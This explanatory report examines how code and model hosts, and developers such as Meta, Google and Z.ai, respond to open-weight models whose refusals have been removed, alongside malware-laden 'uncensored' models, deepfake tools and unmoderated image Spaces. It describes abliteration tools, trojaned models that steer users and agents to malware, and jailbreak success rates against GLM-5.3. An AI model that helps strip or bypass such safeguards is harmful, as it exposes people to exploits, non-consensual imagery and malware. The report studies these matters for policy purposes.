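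Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others. It had also not responded when 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* raised the issue of sexual deepfakes. Staff may have acted on a single complaint without looking at similar models, or the model's title may have made the decision easy. Either would be understandable for a site with millions of repositories, but uploaders can't tell which it was. As on GitHub, the safest course for them is to choose a blander description.

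### Malware inside "uncensored" models

Hugging Face acts more predictably when a file contains malware. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on 26 November 2026 that found five malicious models. Users had downloaded them 2,428 times by the next day. The "victims" in the title are downloads, so the number of people affected may be lower.

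One account had published two of the five models and labelled them uncensored. Both contained a hidden trojan, a program that gives an outsider control of a Windows computer, and the account later altered the models so that their replies would lead users to run the trojan. A second account had published the other three, which targeted AI agents that can run commands on a user's computer.

By 28 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five models for breaching its content policy, according to Faisal (2026) in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*. Downloads had reached 2,807 by then, and a copy of one model was still available on Ollama. 黃 writes in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, an article for the Hong Kong news site HK01, that the company acted after a report. 黃 adds that the account behind the trojan had used names resembling those of popular unreleased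 models to attract searches.

Five infected models from two accounts, on a site with millions of models, don't show that modified models are commonly infected, but they do show that an attacker thought the word "uncensored" would attract victims. Automatic checks offered limited protection. *Hugging Face*, a guide to the site by the Australian regulator eSafety, notes that Hugging Face has a partner scan models for malicious code and shows users the results before they download. In Faisal's tests, however, antivirus programs and a common type of model scanner missed the infected files.

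Hugging Face disabled these models because they contained trojans, not because they lacked safeguards. A file with a trojan is malicious whatever the model will or won't answer, so nobody had to judge the uploader's purpose or weigh a legitimate use. The company was similarly direct a few days later, when security researchers reported 3,501 pages on the site that used fake game cheats to lure people to malware. According to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, Hugging Face had already disabled the pages, while GitHub was still investigating its share of the campaign.

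### Nvidia's purchase

Stokel-Walker wrote that Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face had made Hugging Face's handling of modified models more of an issue. Nvidia's chief executive announced on 3 September 2026, in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), that Nvidia had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face's content policy has not visibly changed since. ConductAtlas' copy of 21 October, seven weeks later, was still dated April 2025.

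Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027, and the US Department of Justice has been asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a main distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Pragya reports in *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* that Huang resigned in November and that Delangue responded by promising to "keep fighting for open-source AI, harder than ever".

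Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to models from every developer and would not require Nvidia's chips. Those promises are about competition, and Nvidia could keep them whether it banned modified models or welcomed them. The companies' lobbying is a slightly better clue to how they will treat such models. In July 2026 Huang shared a letter, which Hugging Face also signed, urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models unduly. A company can oppose government limits and still moderate its own site strictly, but neither company has announced anything that points to a stricter content policy.

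## Why are similar repositories treated differently?

GitHub and Hugging Face both judge a repository largely by its owner's stated purpose, so the same site can treat nearly identical uploads differently. Treatment varies even more between sites, because hosts store different things and answer to different outside groups. Much of the evidence about how hosts decide comes from image models used to make sexual deepfakes, which journalists and researchers have followed more closely than modified language models. In both cases, the host must decide what to do with a file that only some people will use to cause harm.

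Of the other hosts in the comparison, GitLab and Codeberg store source code, as GitHub does, while Ollama's library and ModelScope, a hub run by Alibaba, distribute model weights. Civitai is an American site for sharing image-generation models, and *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) lists it and Hugging Face among the largest open model repositories. Abliteration.ai, a start-up in Palo Alto, removes refusals from open-weight models and sells access to the modified models. It advertises AI that "doesn't say no", according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*.

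| Host | Closest rule | Does the rule mention safeguards? | A known decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Malware policy allows dual-use code; AI tools policy bans projects meant for three kinds of output | No | Defended hosting code like Heretic in May 2026 |
| Hugging Face | Content Policy bans material designed for hacking and sexual material made without consent, among other things | No | Removed one modified model marketed for hacking in October 2026 and left others |
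| Civitai | 2025 ban on models of real people; other current terms not checked | The ban does not | Deleted at least 50,000 models, according to 404 Media |
| Ollama's library | Not checked | Not checked | Still offered a trojan-infected model in late November 2026, after Hugging Face had disabled it |
| GitLab, Codeberg, ModelScope | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Abliteration.ai | Authorised security testing and research only | Yes: it sells models with fewer refusals and leaves safety controls to the customer | Blocks text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm, its spokesperson told Gizmodo |

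"Not checked" does not mean that the host has no rule.

Some of these differences are reasonable. A site that stores code, a site that stores weights and a company that runs a model have different powers over what users do, and each may choose its own rules. It is harder to defend a company applying the same rule differently to similar uploads, because uploaders cannot tell what is allowed and people harmed by a model cannot tell whether a complaint will work.

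### Why a model is harder to judge than a post

A moderator can read the whole of a hateful post, but a model produces nothing until somebody prompts it, and the harm depends on what that person wants and does with the answer. Gorwa and Veale describe three things a host could judge a model by: the uses its developer intends, which moderators can often tell from the title and description; misuse the host has learned about; or what people are likely to do with the model, given its capabilities. In law, these roughly match liability for intent, liability for knowledge, and strict liability, which applies whatever the person intended or knew.

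Moderators can reasonably judge a repository by its intended use, its known misuse or its likely use, and these standards can lead to opposite decisions about the same file. Suppose a modified language model has a neutral description. A moderator who goes by intended use would leave it up, because the uploader has stated no harmful aim. One who waits for known misuse would usually leave it up too, since the host seldom hears of any. One who goes by likely use might remove it, but would then have to remove every other modified copy of an equally capable model.

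Intended use is the easiest of these to judge. The others require a host to foresee uses, monitor events outside its own site or weigh evidence about a model's effects. Social media companies sometimes face such questions, for example when they decide whether a politician's account might provoke violence offline, but most of their moderation is routine. Gorwa and Veale think model hosts have to make these harder judgements much more often.

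A model can also contain material that a moderator would remove if someone posted it openly. GPT-J, which Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned to make GPT-4chan, has memorised at least 1% of its training data. A host usually cannot see a model's training data, so it may not learn what the model can reproduce until people use it.

The written rules do not settle which approach moderators should take. Gorwa and Veale point out that Hugging Face's 2023 list of restricted content mixed several. Some entries depended on what content was "designed" or "created for", others on whether it harmed people or how people used it, and the word "promotes" seemed to cover both purpose and use. Two moderators could therefore apply different entries to the same model and both follow the policy. Hugging Face's policy was still broader than most. Of the eleven marketplaces that Gorwa and Veale compared in November 2023,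 nine had a content policy, but only Hugging Face's and GitHub's explicitly covered more than a model's outputs and uses.

GitHub had a defensible reason to treat two deepfake tools differently, but not to treat copies of one of them differently. In 2018 it apparently put a popular face-swapping tool behind a login, and it seems to have lifted the restriction the following year. In 2019 it quickly removed copies of an app that turned photographs of clothed women into nudes. The tools' purposes explain this difference fairly well. People could use the face-swapping tool for jokes and political satire, and its developers told them not to make inappropriate content with it, whereas the other app could only make nudes. However, some contributors to the face-swapping tool worked on it from anonymous accounts, which Gorwa and Veale take as a sign that they knew how people would use it. Purpose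 does not explain why several copies of the undressing app were still on GitHub in autumn 2023, four years after the company had said that such projects broke its rules.

### Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai announced in May 2025 that it would ban models made to reproduce the likeness of real people, under pressure from payment processors that did not want to be associated with the pornography people made with them. 404 Media, citing work by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich, reports that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 such models. Most were of female celebrities or lesser-known internet personalities.

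Users had begun organising on the chat service Discord to save the models before the ban took effect. They re-uploaded about 5,000 to Hugging Face, and some shared a program for copying models in batches. They disguised the files with names such as "Test model" and kept the real names on a separate website that linked to the copies, so a search for a celebrity's name on Hugging Face would find nothing. 404 Media's reporter traced the models using a spreadsheet from the two researchers that listed everything Civitai had deleted.

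The same files were now banned on one site and available on the other, although their potential for harm had not changed. Part of the reason is that the sites have different rules. Civitai bans models that reproduce a real person, which a moderator can check without guessing how anyone will use them. This also rules out harmless uses. Two of the re-uploaded models were of Vladimir Putin, and people might well want those for satire. Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content made without consent but does not mention likenesses, so a moderator has to connect the file with a sexual purpose. The re-uploaders had deliberately removed the evidence of that purpose from the page.

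Payment companies influence safety policy, but they act on commercial concerns that need not match the scale of the harm. Civitai was particularly exposed to their pressure because its users made mostly pornography. Nothing comparable has happened over modified language models, and 404 Media mentions no such pressure on Hugging Face, which hosts a little pornography alongside a great many ordinary research models. A payment company would have less to object to there. Civitai's experience also suggests that a ban on one site achieves less when users can move the files to another, though the 5,000 re-uploads were only a tenth of the 50,000 deleted models. Others may have gone elsewhere.

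### Acting on reports

The re-uploaded models were still online more than a week after 404 Media reported on them, according to *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, an article by the AI news site Transformer. Transformer also found dozens of others with openly pornographic file names. Most were small add-on files that make an image generator reproduce a particular celebrity. A few accounts had uploaded most of the material, and one described its ties to the archiving effort in its profile.

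Transformer sent Hugging Face the address of every model it had looked at. The company removed some and left others up, including one for making videos of an actress. That model's description referred to a film released when she was 15. Hugging Face did not ban the uploaders' accounts. Transformer briefly searched again and found many more models of the same kind from the same uploaders.

Whether a model stayed up on Hugging Face seems to have depended partly on whether a journalist had emailed the company a link to it. The company's spokesperson, Brigitte Tousignant, said its team was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines" and invited people to report any they knew of. She did not answer when Transformer asked whether the company looked for such models itself.

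Hugging Face applied one rule inconsistently. The policy's ban on sexual content without consent plainly covers a celebrity model with a pornographic file name, and the models that Hugging Face removed do not appear to have differed from the ones it left up. Relying on reports is a sensible starting point for a site with millions of repositories, but here a report had already identified the uploaders, and checking the other models in those few accounts would have taken little time. Relying on reports also doesn't explain why some models on Transformer's list stayed up. Staff may have decided that those fell outside the rule, or they may have missed them.

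### Xi Jinping and Joe Biden

The clearest complaint of political bias concerns the Xi Jinping singing models. Hugging Face removed them but kept hosting models that did essentially the same with Joe Biden, then the US president, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. A co-founder who removed one of the Xi models said that it served "political purposes", which the licence of the underlying software did not allow, and that Hugging Face's terms prohibited impersonation without consent.

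The second reason applies to Biden too, since he had presumably not agreed to sing either. The first might explain the difference if the Biden models were built on different software, but 404 Media, which reported the comparison, does not say whether they were. It is also possible that somebody complained only about the Xi models. Gorwa and Veale could not establish who had asked for the removal. It might have been the software's owner, a government or an ordinary user.

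A few weeks before 404 Media's article, Hugging Face confirmed that China was blocking its site and called this "regrettable". The block gave the company an obvious motive to avoid offending the Chinese government, but that motive is the only evidence of political favour. A staff member who received a complaint citing a real licence clause could have made the same decision without thinking about Beijing. The evidence supports a charge of inconsistency better than one of political favour.

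GitHub faced similar requests in 2021, when the Beijing Network Industry Association asked it to remove Xi voice tools, saying they harmed China's "national honor and interest". Gorwa and Veale could still open many of them from European internet addresses, so GitHub apparently declined to remove them worldwide. Both hosts made reasonable decisions, but on different questions. GitHub had to decide whether Chinese law should determine what people elsewhere can see, while Hugging Face had to decide whether an uploader had broken a licence.

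Hugging Face's approach has an awkward consequence. The company will enforce a licence without a formal complaint from its owner, and it recognises any licence that uploaders have ever used on the site, including some with unusual conditions. The licence for Baichuan 2, a Chinese language model, requires users to obey the laws of the People's Republic of China. If Hugging Face enforced that clause as readily as it enforced the singing software's ban on political uses, an uploader in Paris could lose a repository for breaking Chinese law. The ban on political uses has a similar effect, since it prohibits satire that most democracies protect.

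### A clear rule with little checking

Weak enforcement is easiest to see when a rule leaves little room for interpretation. Hugging Face forbids sexual content made without the consent of the people in it and any sexual content involving minors. In July 2026 the watchdog AI Forensics published a study of how well the company's "Spaces" comply with these rules. Spaces are small user-made applications that let visitors use AI models in a browser, with the models running on computers supplied by Hugging Face. In this report's terms, a Space is closer to a hosted service than to a stored file.

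In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories on 25 June 2026. They had an AI model read the code of those that produce images or video, looking for any check on what users put in or what came out. Only 3% of these Spaces checked their output, usually with a ready-made filter that came with an older image model, and none checked the user's text or picture.

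A missing filter matters less if the model itself refuses, so the researchers next tested whether the models would. They gave the models behind the nine highest-ranked image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a person and asked each model in plain words to undress the person. Seven complied. The researchers used a single request and didn't try to get around refusals, so the result is a fair indication of what an ordinary visitor would get. However, the test covered only nine models and provides little evidence about less popular ones.

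They then ran their own image-editing Spaces for a week, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. Of 1,081 distinct requests, 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 6.7% concerned a minor, and 83% asked to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, who was a woman in 95% of those cases. A recognisable public figure was involved in 3.6% of requests, so rules that protect celebrities would miss nearly all of these requests.

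The 73% is the least reliable of these numbers. Bouchaud and Semenzin call it a lower bound, because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual. But it could also be too high, because people refused by other tools may be the most likely to try an unknown one, and someone who gets an error message may reword the request, which would count as a new one. An AI model sorted the requests, with the researchers checking a sample, and they could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people. Even if the true figure were much lower, the problem would be serious, given how easily the tools complied.

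The study drew a quick political response. In a letter that the Joint Economic Committee (2026) released on 30 July, Senator Maggie Hassan, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Hugging Face to explain by 20 August how it reviews Spaces before they go public and how many it had removed. She cited the company's reported replies to Wired magazine, which acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools adopt but said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible.

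AI Forensics disputed the idea that Spaces cannot be moderated. Its paper *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) reported that 83% of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces at the time used Gradio, a toolkit that lets other programs send requests to an application automatically. A host could therefore send each Space a test picture and use existing software to check whether the output was sexual and still showed the same face. AI Forensics built such a system and found several Spaces that would undress the person in the picture.

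They acknowledge that the test has limits. Somebody has to choose how similar two faces must be to count as a match, nudity detectors miss degrading pictures of clothed people, and the test does not work on tools that generate images of a celebrity from a name alone. About a sixth of the popular Spaces did not use Gradio, and some of those would need another method.

Hugging Face's reply is compatible with this proposal. Scanning every picture that every Space produces would be a huge task, because users write the code and can arrange it as they like, but testing popular Spaces occasionally would be much less work. Even if the company's objection to scanning everything holds, it is no reason to skip occasional tests. Seven of the nine leading tools failed such a test, which is hard to explain if anyone was already running one.

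These cases show that a clear rule does not by itself produce consistent results, but they don't show that Hugging Face treats Spaces more leniently than stored models. A ban on modified language models would be about as clear as the ban on non-consensual sexual images, and would need the same kind of checking. Hugging Face would also have more reason to check a Space than a download, since it supplies the computers that run the Space and can switch it off.

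### Abliteration.ai

A company that runs a modified model itself has more control over its use than any file host, but Abliteration.ai uses that control sparingly. *Developer-Controlled Security AI*, a page on its site, limits the service to "authorized security testing and research" and requires customers to have written permission for any system they target. The company says there that it investigates abuse and can suspend accounts, but it also promises not to keep customers' prompts or the model's replies by default, which probably leaves it little evidence of abuse to examine.

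Abliteration.ai also knows little about its customers. It has not yet set up robust identity checks, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. The company therefore largely takes customers at their word when they claim to be testing a client's network, and a criminal can make the same claim.

Responsibility for everything else passes to the customer. On whether "uncensored" means no rules, *Uncensored LLM API with developer-owned controls* (2026) tells customers that "your application still owns legal, safety, and policy controls". The company sells a separate tool that can block, rewrite or log requests according to rules the customer writes. Its sample rules for security teams allow writing exploits but send requests for templates that trick people into giving up information to a person for review. The tool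 may be useful to a business with a reputation to protect, but customers with bad intentions don't have to buy it.

The company's spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models will not write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm, and cannot make images or video. SC Media reports that the company is also working on preventing violence. These limits leave out most of what trained refusals normally cover, and the company advertises that its model refused only 3 of 100 requests on a test of harmful behaviour.

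Whether this difference from GitHub and Hugging Face is reasonable depends on how much weight one gives to control. Abliteration.ai argues that security workers need a model that will behave like an attacker, and its co-founder, who goes by Devon, told TechCrunch that he wants defenders to "move as fast as possible". Some security firms agree with him, while others prefer to adapt existing models. Some demand also came from people with no interest in hacking. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology.

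That argument supports selling the service to people who can show that they do security work, but gives less support for selling it to anyone who ticks a box. A hosted service has less excuse than a model hub for such loose access, because it can check customers before answering their requests and cut them off later. Hugging Face kept GPT-4chan blocked because it could find no way to limit a downloaded file to researchers. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* proposes extending legal obligations to the companies that run models, as well as those that make them. Abliteration.ai already bans two subjects, which suggests that it could refuse others.

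## What have AI developers done about modified versions of their models?

Google, Meta and Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, have published open-weight models whose safeguards other people then removed. Developers have responded with public statements, legal notices, licence terms that forbid tampering, and changes to what they release. Only a change made before release can limit what a modified model can do. The other responses can at most influence people who already have the weights.

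### What Google and Meta told the Financial Times

When the Financial Times asked for comment in May 2026, Google replied that "abliteration is a known technical challenge facing all open models", The Irish Times reported. Google also said its open models undergo rigorous safety evaluations before launch "to help prevent these kinds of troubling examples".

The first statement is accurate. A month earlier, Alice, the newspaper's partner in the tests, had found the same weakness in all six models it tried. Weidmann told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4, a newer Google model than the one tested, within 90 minutes of its release. Google's admission is useful to anyone who was relying on a downloaded model's refusals.

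The second statement is harder to accept because the troubling examples came from a copy of Gemma 3 with its refusals removed. Evaluation before launch could help prevent them only if Google tested such a copy and then changed or withheld the model because of the result. In the quoted reply, Google mentions neither step, nor any action against the modified copies or the tool.

Meta declined to comment. A person close to the company said that it assesses what its open models can do before it releases them, under a policy called the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Meta does not release a version that it judges to pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigation measures. The policy at least covers a model's capabilities, which matter more than its refusals once someone can remove the refusals. But it is unclear which measures Meta accepts as sufficient. If trained refusals count,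 a model could pass the check because of a protection that the newspaper removed in less than ten minutes.

### Meta's notice to Heretic

When Meta declined to comment, it had already acted against Heretic. By 21 May, four days before the Financial Times published its findings, Heretic had announced that a company representing Meta had sent it a legal notice. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a summary of the announcement as it appeared on Reddit, reports that the project removed all its derivatives of Llama models from the repositories it controlled.

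The project complied mockingly, announcing that it was "recanting" the models and criticising how Meta had developed Llama. The statement's closing commitment to AI "controlled by those who have always known what is best for humanity" is almost certainly sarcastic, though Techyon treats it as sincere.

AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* says that Meta's legal claims in the notice have not been fully disclosed and guesses that they concerned the Llama licence. That guess is sensible because the licence terms for recent Llama models forbid removing safety measures. Meta could also have relied on copyright or its trademark.

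After the notice, the project quickly withdrew the models it had published, and Meta did not have to go to court. But the project kept the tool, which people could still use on any Llama model they had downloaded. The withdrawal also did not affect modified Llama models that other accounts had uploaded.

The notice also gave the project a reason to depend less on American hosts. The project set up a mirror, a second copy of its code, on Codeberg in Germany, planned others, and said it was developing ways to keep its models available without relying on any one provider. Meta may therefore have removed some models but made the tool harder to remove.

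Meta had sent takedown notices about its models before, but over a leak. In February 2023 it offered the weights of LLaMA, its first model of that name, only to researchers who applied for them. Somebody leaked the files on the forum 4chan about a week later. In March, Meta sent copyright notices to hosts, and GitHub took down a repository containing a script that downloaded the leaked weights. Copies survived elsewhere.

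The 2023 complaint was simpler because Meta had never given the public permission to have the files. Meta has since published newer Llama models for anyone to download and alter, so to object to someone's copy of these it has to show that the person broke a condition of the licence, or rely on some other right. Copyright alone may be a weak basis. It normally requires a human author, but a training process sets the weights, so it is unsettled whether copyright protects them at all.

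Meta was also willing to pursue a tool in the earlier case, when GitHub took down a repository that held a script but no weights. But that script's only purpose was to fetch files that Meta had not released to the public, while Heretic works on models from many developers, most of whom have not complained about it.

### Which licences forbid removing safeguards

Under Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, users may not deliberately "circumvent or remove" safety measures or limits on use, switch on functions that Meta has disabled, or "facilitate" any of these actions. Abliteration fits that description well, and "facilitate" might also cover publishing a modified copy for others to use.

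Meta put the clause in a list of ways to "violate the law or others' rights", so an uploader could argue that editing a file on his own computer does neither. But Meta introduced the list with the word "including", which suggests that it regards everything on the list as a violation in itself.

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) requires users to follow the company's acceptable use policy, so anyone who alters a Llama model and uploads the result is bound by that policy. Someone who writes a general tool for removing safeguards and never downloads a Llama model is not bound by it, because they have not accepted the licence. This may be one reason Meta's notice led the Heretic project to withdraw its models but not its software.

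Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, Meta owns the original model and any derivatives it makes or commissions, while other people own the changes they make. The licence also requires people who build models from Meta's to include "Llama" in the new models' names, and allows them to use the name only for that purpose. A modified model that follows this rule carries Meta's brand, so Meta has a commercial reason to object to it as well as a safety one.

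Google's own terms for Gemma 3 also prohibit attempts to bypass the model's safety filters, so Google could have complained about the modified copies that the Financial Times asked about.

Other developers have given up this kind of control by releasing their models under the MIT licence. It lets anyone use, copy, modify, publish and sell the licensed material, provided they keep the copyright notice and the licence text with it. It has no terms on safety or permitted uses. Someone who strips the refusals from an MIT-licensed model and uploads the result with the notice in place has complied with the licence, so the developer has no breach to report to Hugging Face. The developer could still object to misuse of its trademark or to anything illegal.

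Apache 2.0, another common licence, also lets people change the files for any purpose, but requires them to mark the files they have changed. OpenAI chose it for gpt-oss. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, uses permissive licences such as MIT, according to Financial Express. Z.ai used the MIT licence for a model with 320 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* in the newsletter The Batch. If the same licence covers the rest of the GLM-5.3 family, Z.ai could not have used it to demand the removal of the modified copies on Hugging Face, even the one marketed for hacking.

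This gap already existed in 2024. Kevin Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, published by the university research centre Stanford CRFM (2024), examines 30 policies and lists models that had none, most of them under Apache 2.0 or MIT licences. Some developers of the models without policies put their warnings in the model card, the document that describes a model. One advised against letting its model interact with people without further guardrails and the users' consent. A developer can hardly enforce such advice.

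Meta has also become more permissive. In August 2026, three months after the Heretic notice, it released Muse Glimmer, a smaller model, under Apache 2.0. In *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, Saini (2026) reported that Meta wanted to win developers back from Chinese rivals, and quoted Amanda Brock, who runs the industry body OpenUK, calling the model's terms "markedly different from Llama". Meta would have a much weaker licence claim against a modified Glimmer than any it may have had against Heretic's Llama models.

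Meta restricted its next release, Muse Spark Open, more tightly, but the restrictions that Financial Express describes are commercial. A business with more than $20 million in yearly revenue must sign a separate agreement with Meta before it sells hosted access to the model or to the output of its derivatives. This requirement gives Meta some say over large companies that want to sell modified versions, but it doesn't affect start-ups below the threshold or hobbyists who upload modified copies for free.

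A clause against removing safeguards also does little when the developer can't see who is breaking it. In 2024 Reuters reported that the Chinese military had used Llama models to develop AI tools, and Meta replied that any such use was unauthorised and broke its policy. Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* argued that the policy "has no teeth", because Meta cannot stop anyone from using weights it has published.

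Transformer's argument is right about private use, but Meta can see a modified model on a public hub and complain to the uploader or the host. The Heretic project, whose author was publicly known, complied after a single notice. An anonymous uploader would have less reason to worry, but Hugging Face could still remove the files.

### Filtering the training data

Removing a model's refusals does not give it knowledge it never learned. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had used this idea for gpt-oss by removing dangerous material from the models' training data.

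Ethayarajh, the University of Chicago researcher, doubted that this was enough. He told the newspaper that such models might be "naive" and fail to notice malicious use, and that it was "not clear at all" that a model trained without harmful data would become a "goody two-shoes".

His worry about naivety applies mainly to a model that still has its safeguards. To refuse a request for help with a poison, a model has to recognise what the person is trying to make, and it may miss the signs if it has too little knowledge of poisons. Once somebody has removed the refusals, the model will answer whether or not it recognises the danger, and its lack of knowledge then protects people by making its answers poor. Filtering may therefore make the original model slightly worse at refusing while making the modified copy less useful to a poisoner.

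The second doubt is more serious, because harmful requests differ in how much special knowledge they need. Filtering suits subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, where the danger lies in specific facts that a developer can try to find and delete. It suits hacking much less, since a model that writes and repairs software well has already learned most of what it needs to attack software. Filtering would also do little about fraud or harassment, which mostly require fluent writing. And a person with the weights and enough skill can train the missing material back in, or supply it from a book, although this takes more work than running a free tool.

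In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the American AI developer Thinking Machines says it is studying whether it can separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence. Because a release cannot be undone, the company also favours releasing models in stages and supporting defenders before everyone has access.

### Testing models and holding them back

Developers often test a model before and after they add protections. Meta reported doing this for Muse Spark, the model behind its Meta AI assistant, in its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*. It judged that the model's chemical and biological capabilities had probably reached its "high risk" category before it applied safeguards. Meta released the model after adding several layers of protection.

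For a closed model, the result after protections is what matters, because people use that version. The result before protections deserves more attention when the model is open-weight, because someone who removes the refusals and runs it without outside filters has something close to the unprotected version.

Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026), Meta gave the model extra safety training because users can modify open-weight models and run them on their own, and the model passed the company's release criteria. The Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, An 816-Billion-Parameter Open-Weight AI Model* cites a blog post that similarly describes the training as making the model harder to misuse even when no guardrails are built around it.

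Extra training of this kind should help against people who run the unmodified model and try to talk it into something harmful. It is less likely to stop someone who edits the weights, since stronger safety training seemed to make no difference in Alice's tests. Meta's criteria would be more reassuring if they required an acceptable result from a copy with its refusals removed, but the public accounts of the release do not describe such a requirement.

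A developer can also decide not to publish the weights. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Muse Wonder, a more advanced model that Meta launched shortly before Muse Spark Open, is closed for now.

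Keeping a model's weights private is the surest protection against modified versions, provided that nobody steals the weights, but it also withholds them from researchers and from businesses that want to run their own models. Meta also has commercial reasons to keep its best model, Muse Wonder, closed, so its decision is weak evidence that it considered the model too dangerous to release. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, recently suggested that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret.

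### Z.ai's delay and Anthropic's criticism

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai wanted the time to test and strengthen its safeguards. During the delay, only selected security partners would have access, in controlled environments. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model's hacking ability by having it practise cyber tasks.

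A researcher at Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, said that to their knowledge this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), which quotes the researcher, also reports Z.ai's claims that it had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

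A downloaded copy has only one of these protections, the trained refusals, and its holder can remove them. The two-week restriction is therefore useful mainly because it lets defenders look for flaws in their own software before attackers have the model. The Batch contrasts this temporary restriction with the rules at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting security flaws. Three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a warning about open-weight models with advanced cyber skills.

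On 29 September, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which criticised Z.ai for releasing the model "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse". Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, but acknowledged that defenders could benefit too.

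The researchers had good evidence that GLM-5.3 was capable. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that its 12% success rate on browser exploits was close to the 14% of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to a limited group because of its hacking ability. Twelve days before Anthropic's report, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models, had separately assessed GLM-5.3 and, according to Fasano and colleagues, called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

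Anthropic tested two different weaknesses in the model's safeguards. The first was in the model as Z.ai released it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, this version refused plainly worded harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models did, but it gave way easily to simple tricks. Z.ai can fairly take the blame for that, since better training might have made the tricks less effective. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) had also found the previous version's performance on safeguards and security to be "mixed".

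The other weakness appeared when Anthropic's researchers removed the refusals from Z.ai's model. The altered copy refused only 6% of harmful requests in their test, and Kumari reports that it could still do most of its normal tasks. Tom's Hardware found this unsurprising because modified open-weight models were already common on Hugging Face. Google had said in May that the same problem affects all open models. The result is a reason for caution about publishing the weights of any model this capable, but it does not show that Z.ai had been more careless than Google or Meta. The comparison with Claude helps little here because outsiders cannot edit Claude's weights.

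Tom's Hardware also pointed out that running a modified GLM-5.3 at a usable speed takes far more computing power than most home computers have. That is less of an obstacle for a criminal group that can rent machines. Z.ai also offers a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, which in Anthropic's tests turned two publicly known flaws into an exploit for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, with 20 minutes of a person's attention.

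Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. It sells access to closed models, which compete with free Chinese ones, and it was preparing to go public when the report appeared. Customers and regulators who accept that powerful open-weight models are dangerous have a reason to prefer Anthropic's models. CAISI sells no models, and its findings on what GLM-5.3 can do support Anthropic's, although the US government has its own rivalry with China. Neither interest undermines the measurements much, but Anthropic's matters more to the conclusion that the harm outweighs the benefit to defenders, which is a judgement. One such benefit was Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate its own break-in.

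## What does the law require of a host that is told about such a repository?

Suppose Hugging Face receives a complaint about a language model whose uploader has removed its refusals. The model produces only text, and its page describes it neutrally. The complainant lists subjects the model will now help with, from poisons to extremist propaganda, and asks Hugging Face to remove it. Hugging Face could do so under its own policy. The law in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom would usually let it leave the model up, but the complaint would carry more weight in Australia. The company would have much less choice if the model had been built to make sexual images of children or to undress people in photographs.

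### European Union: handling the notice

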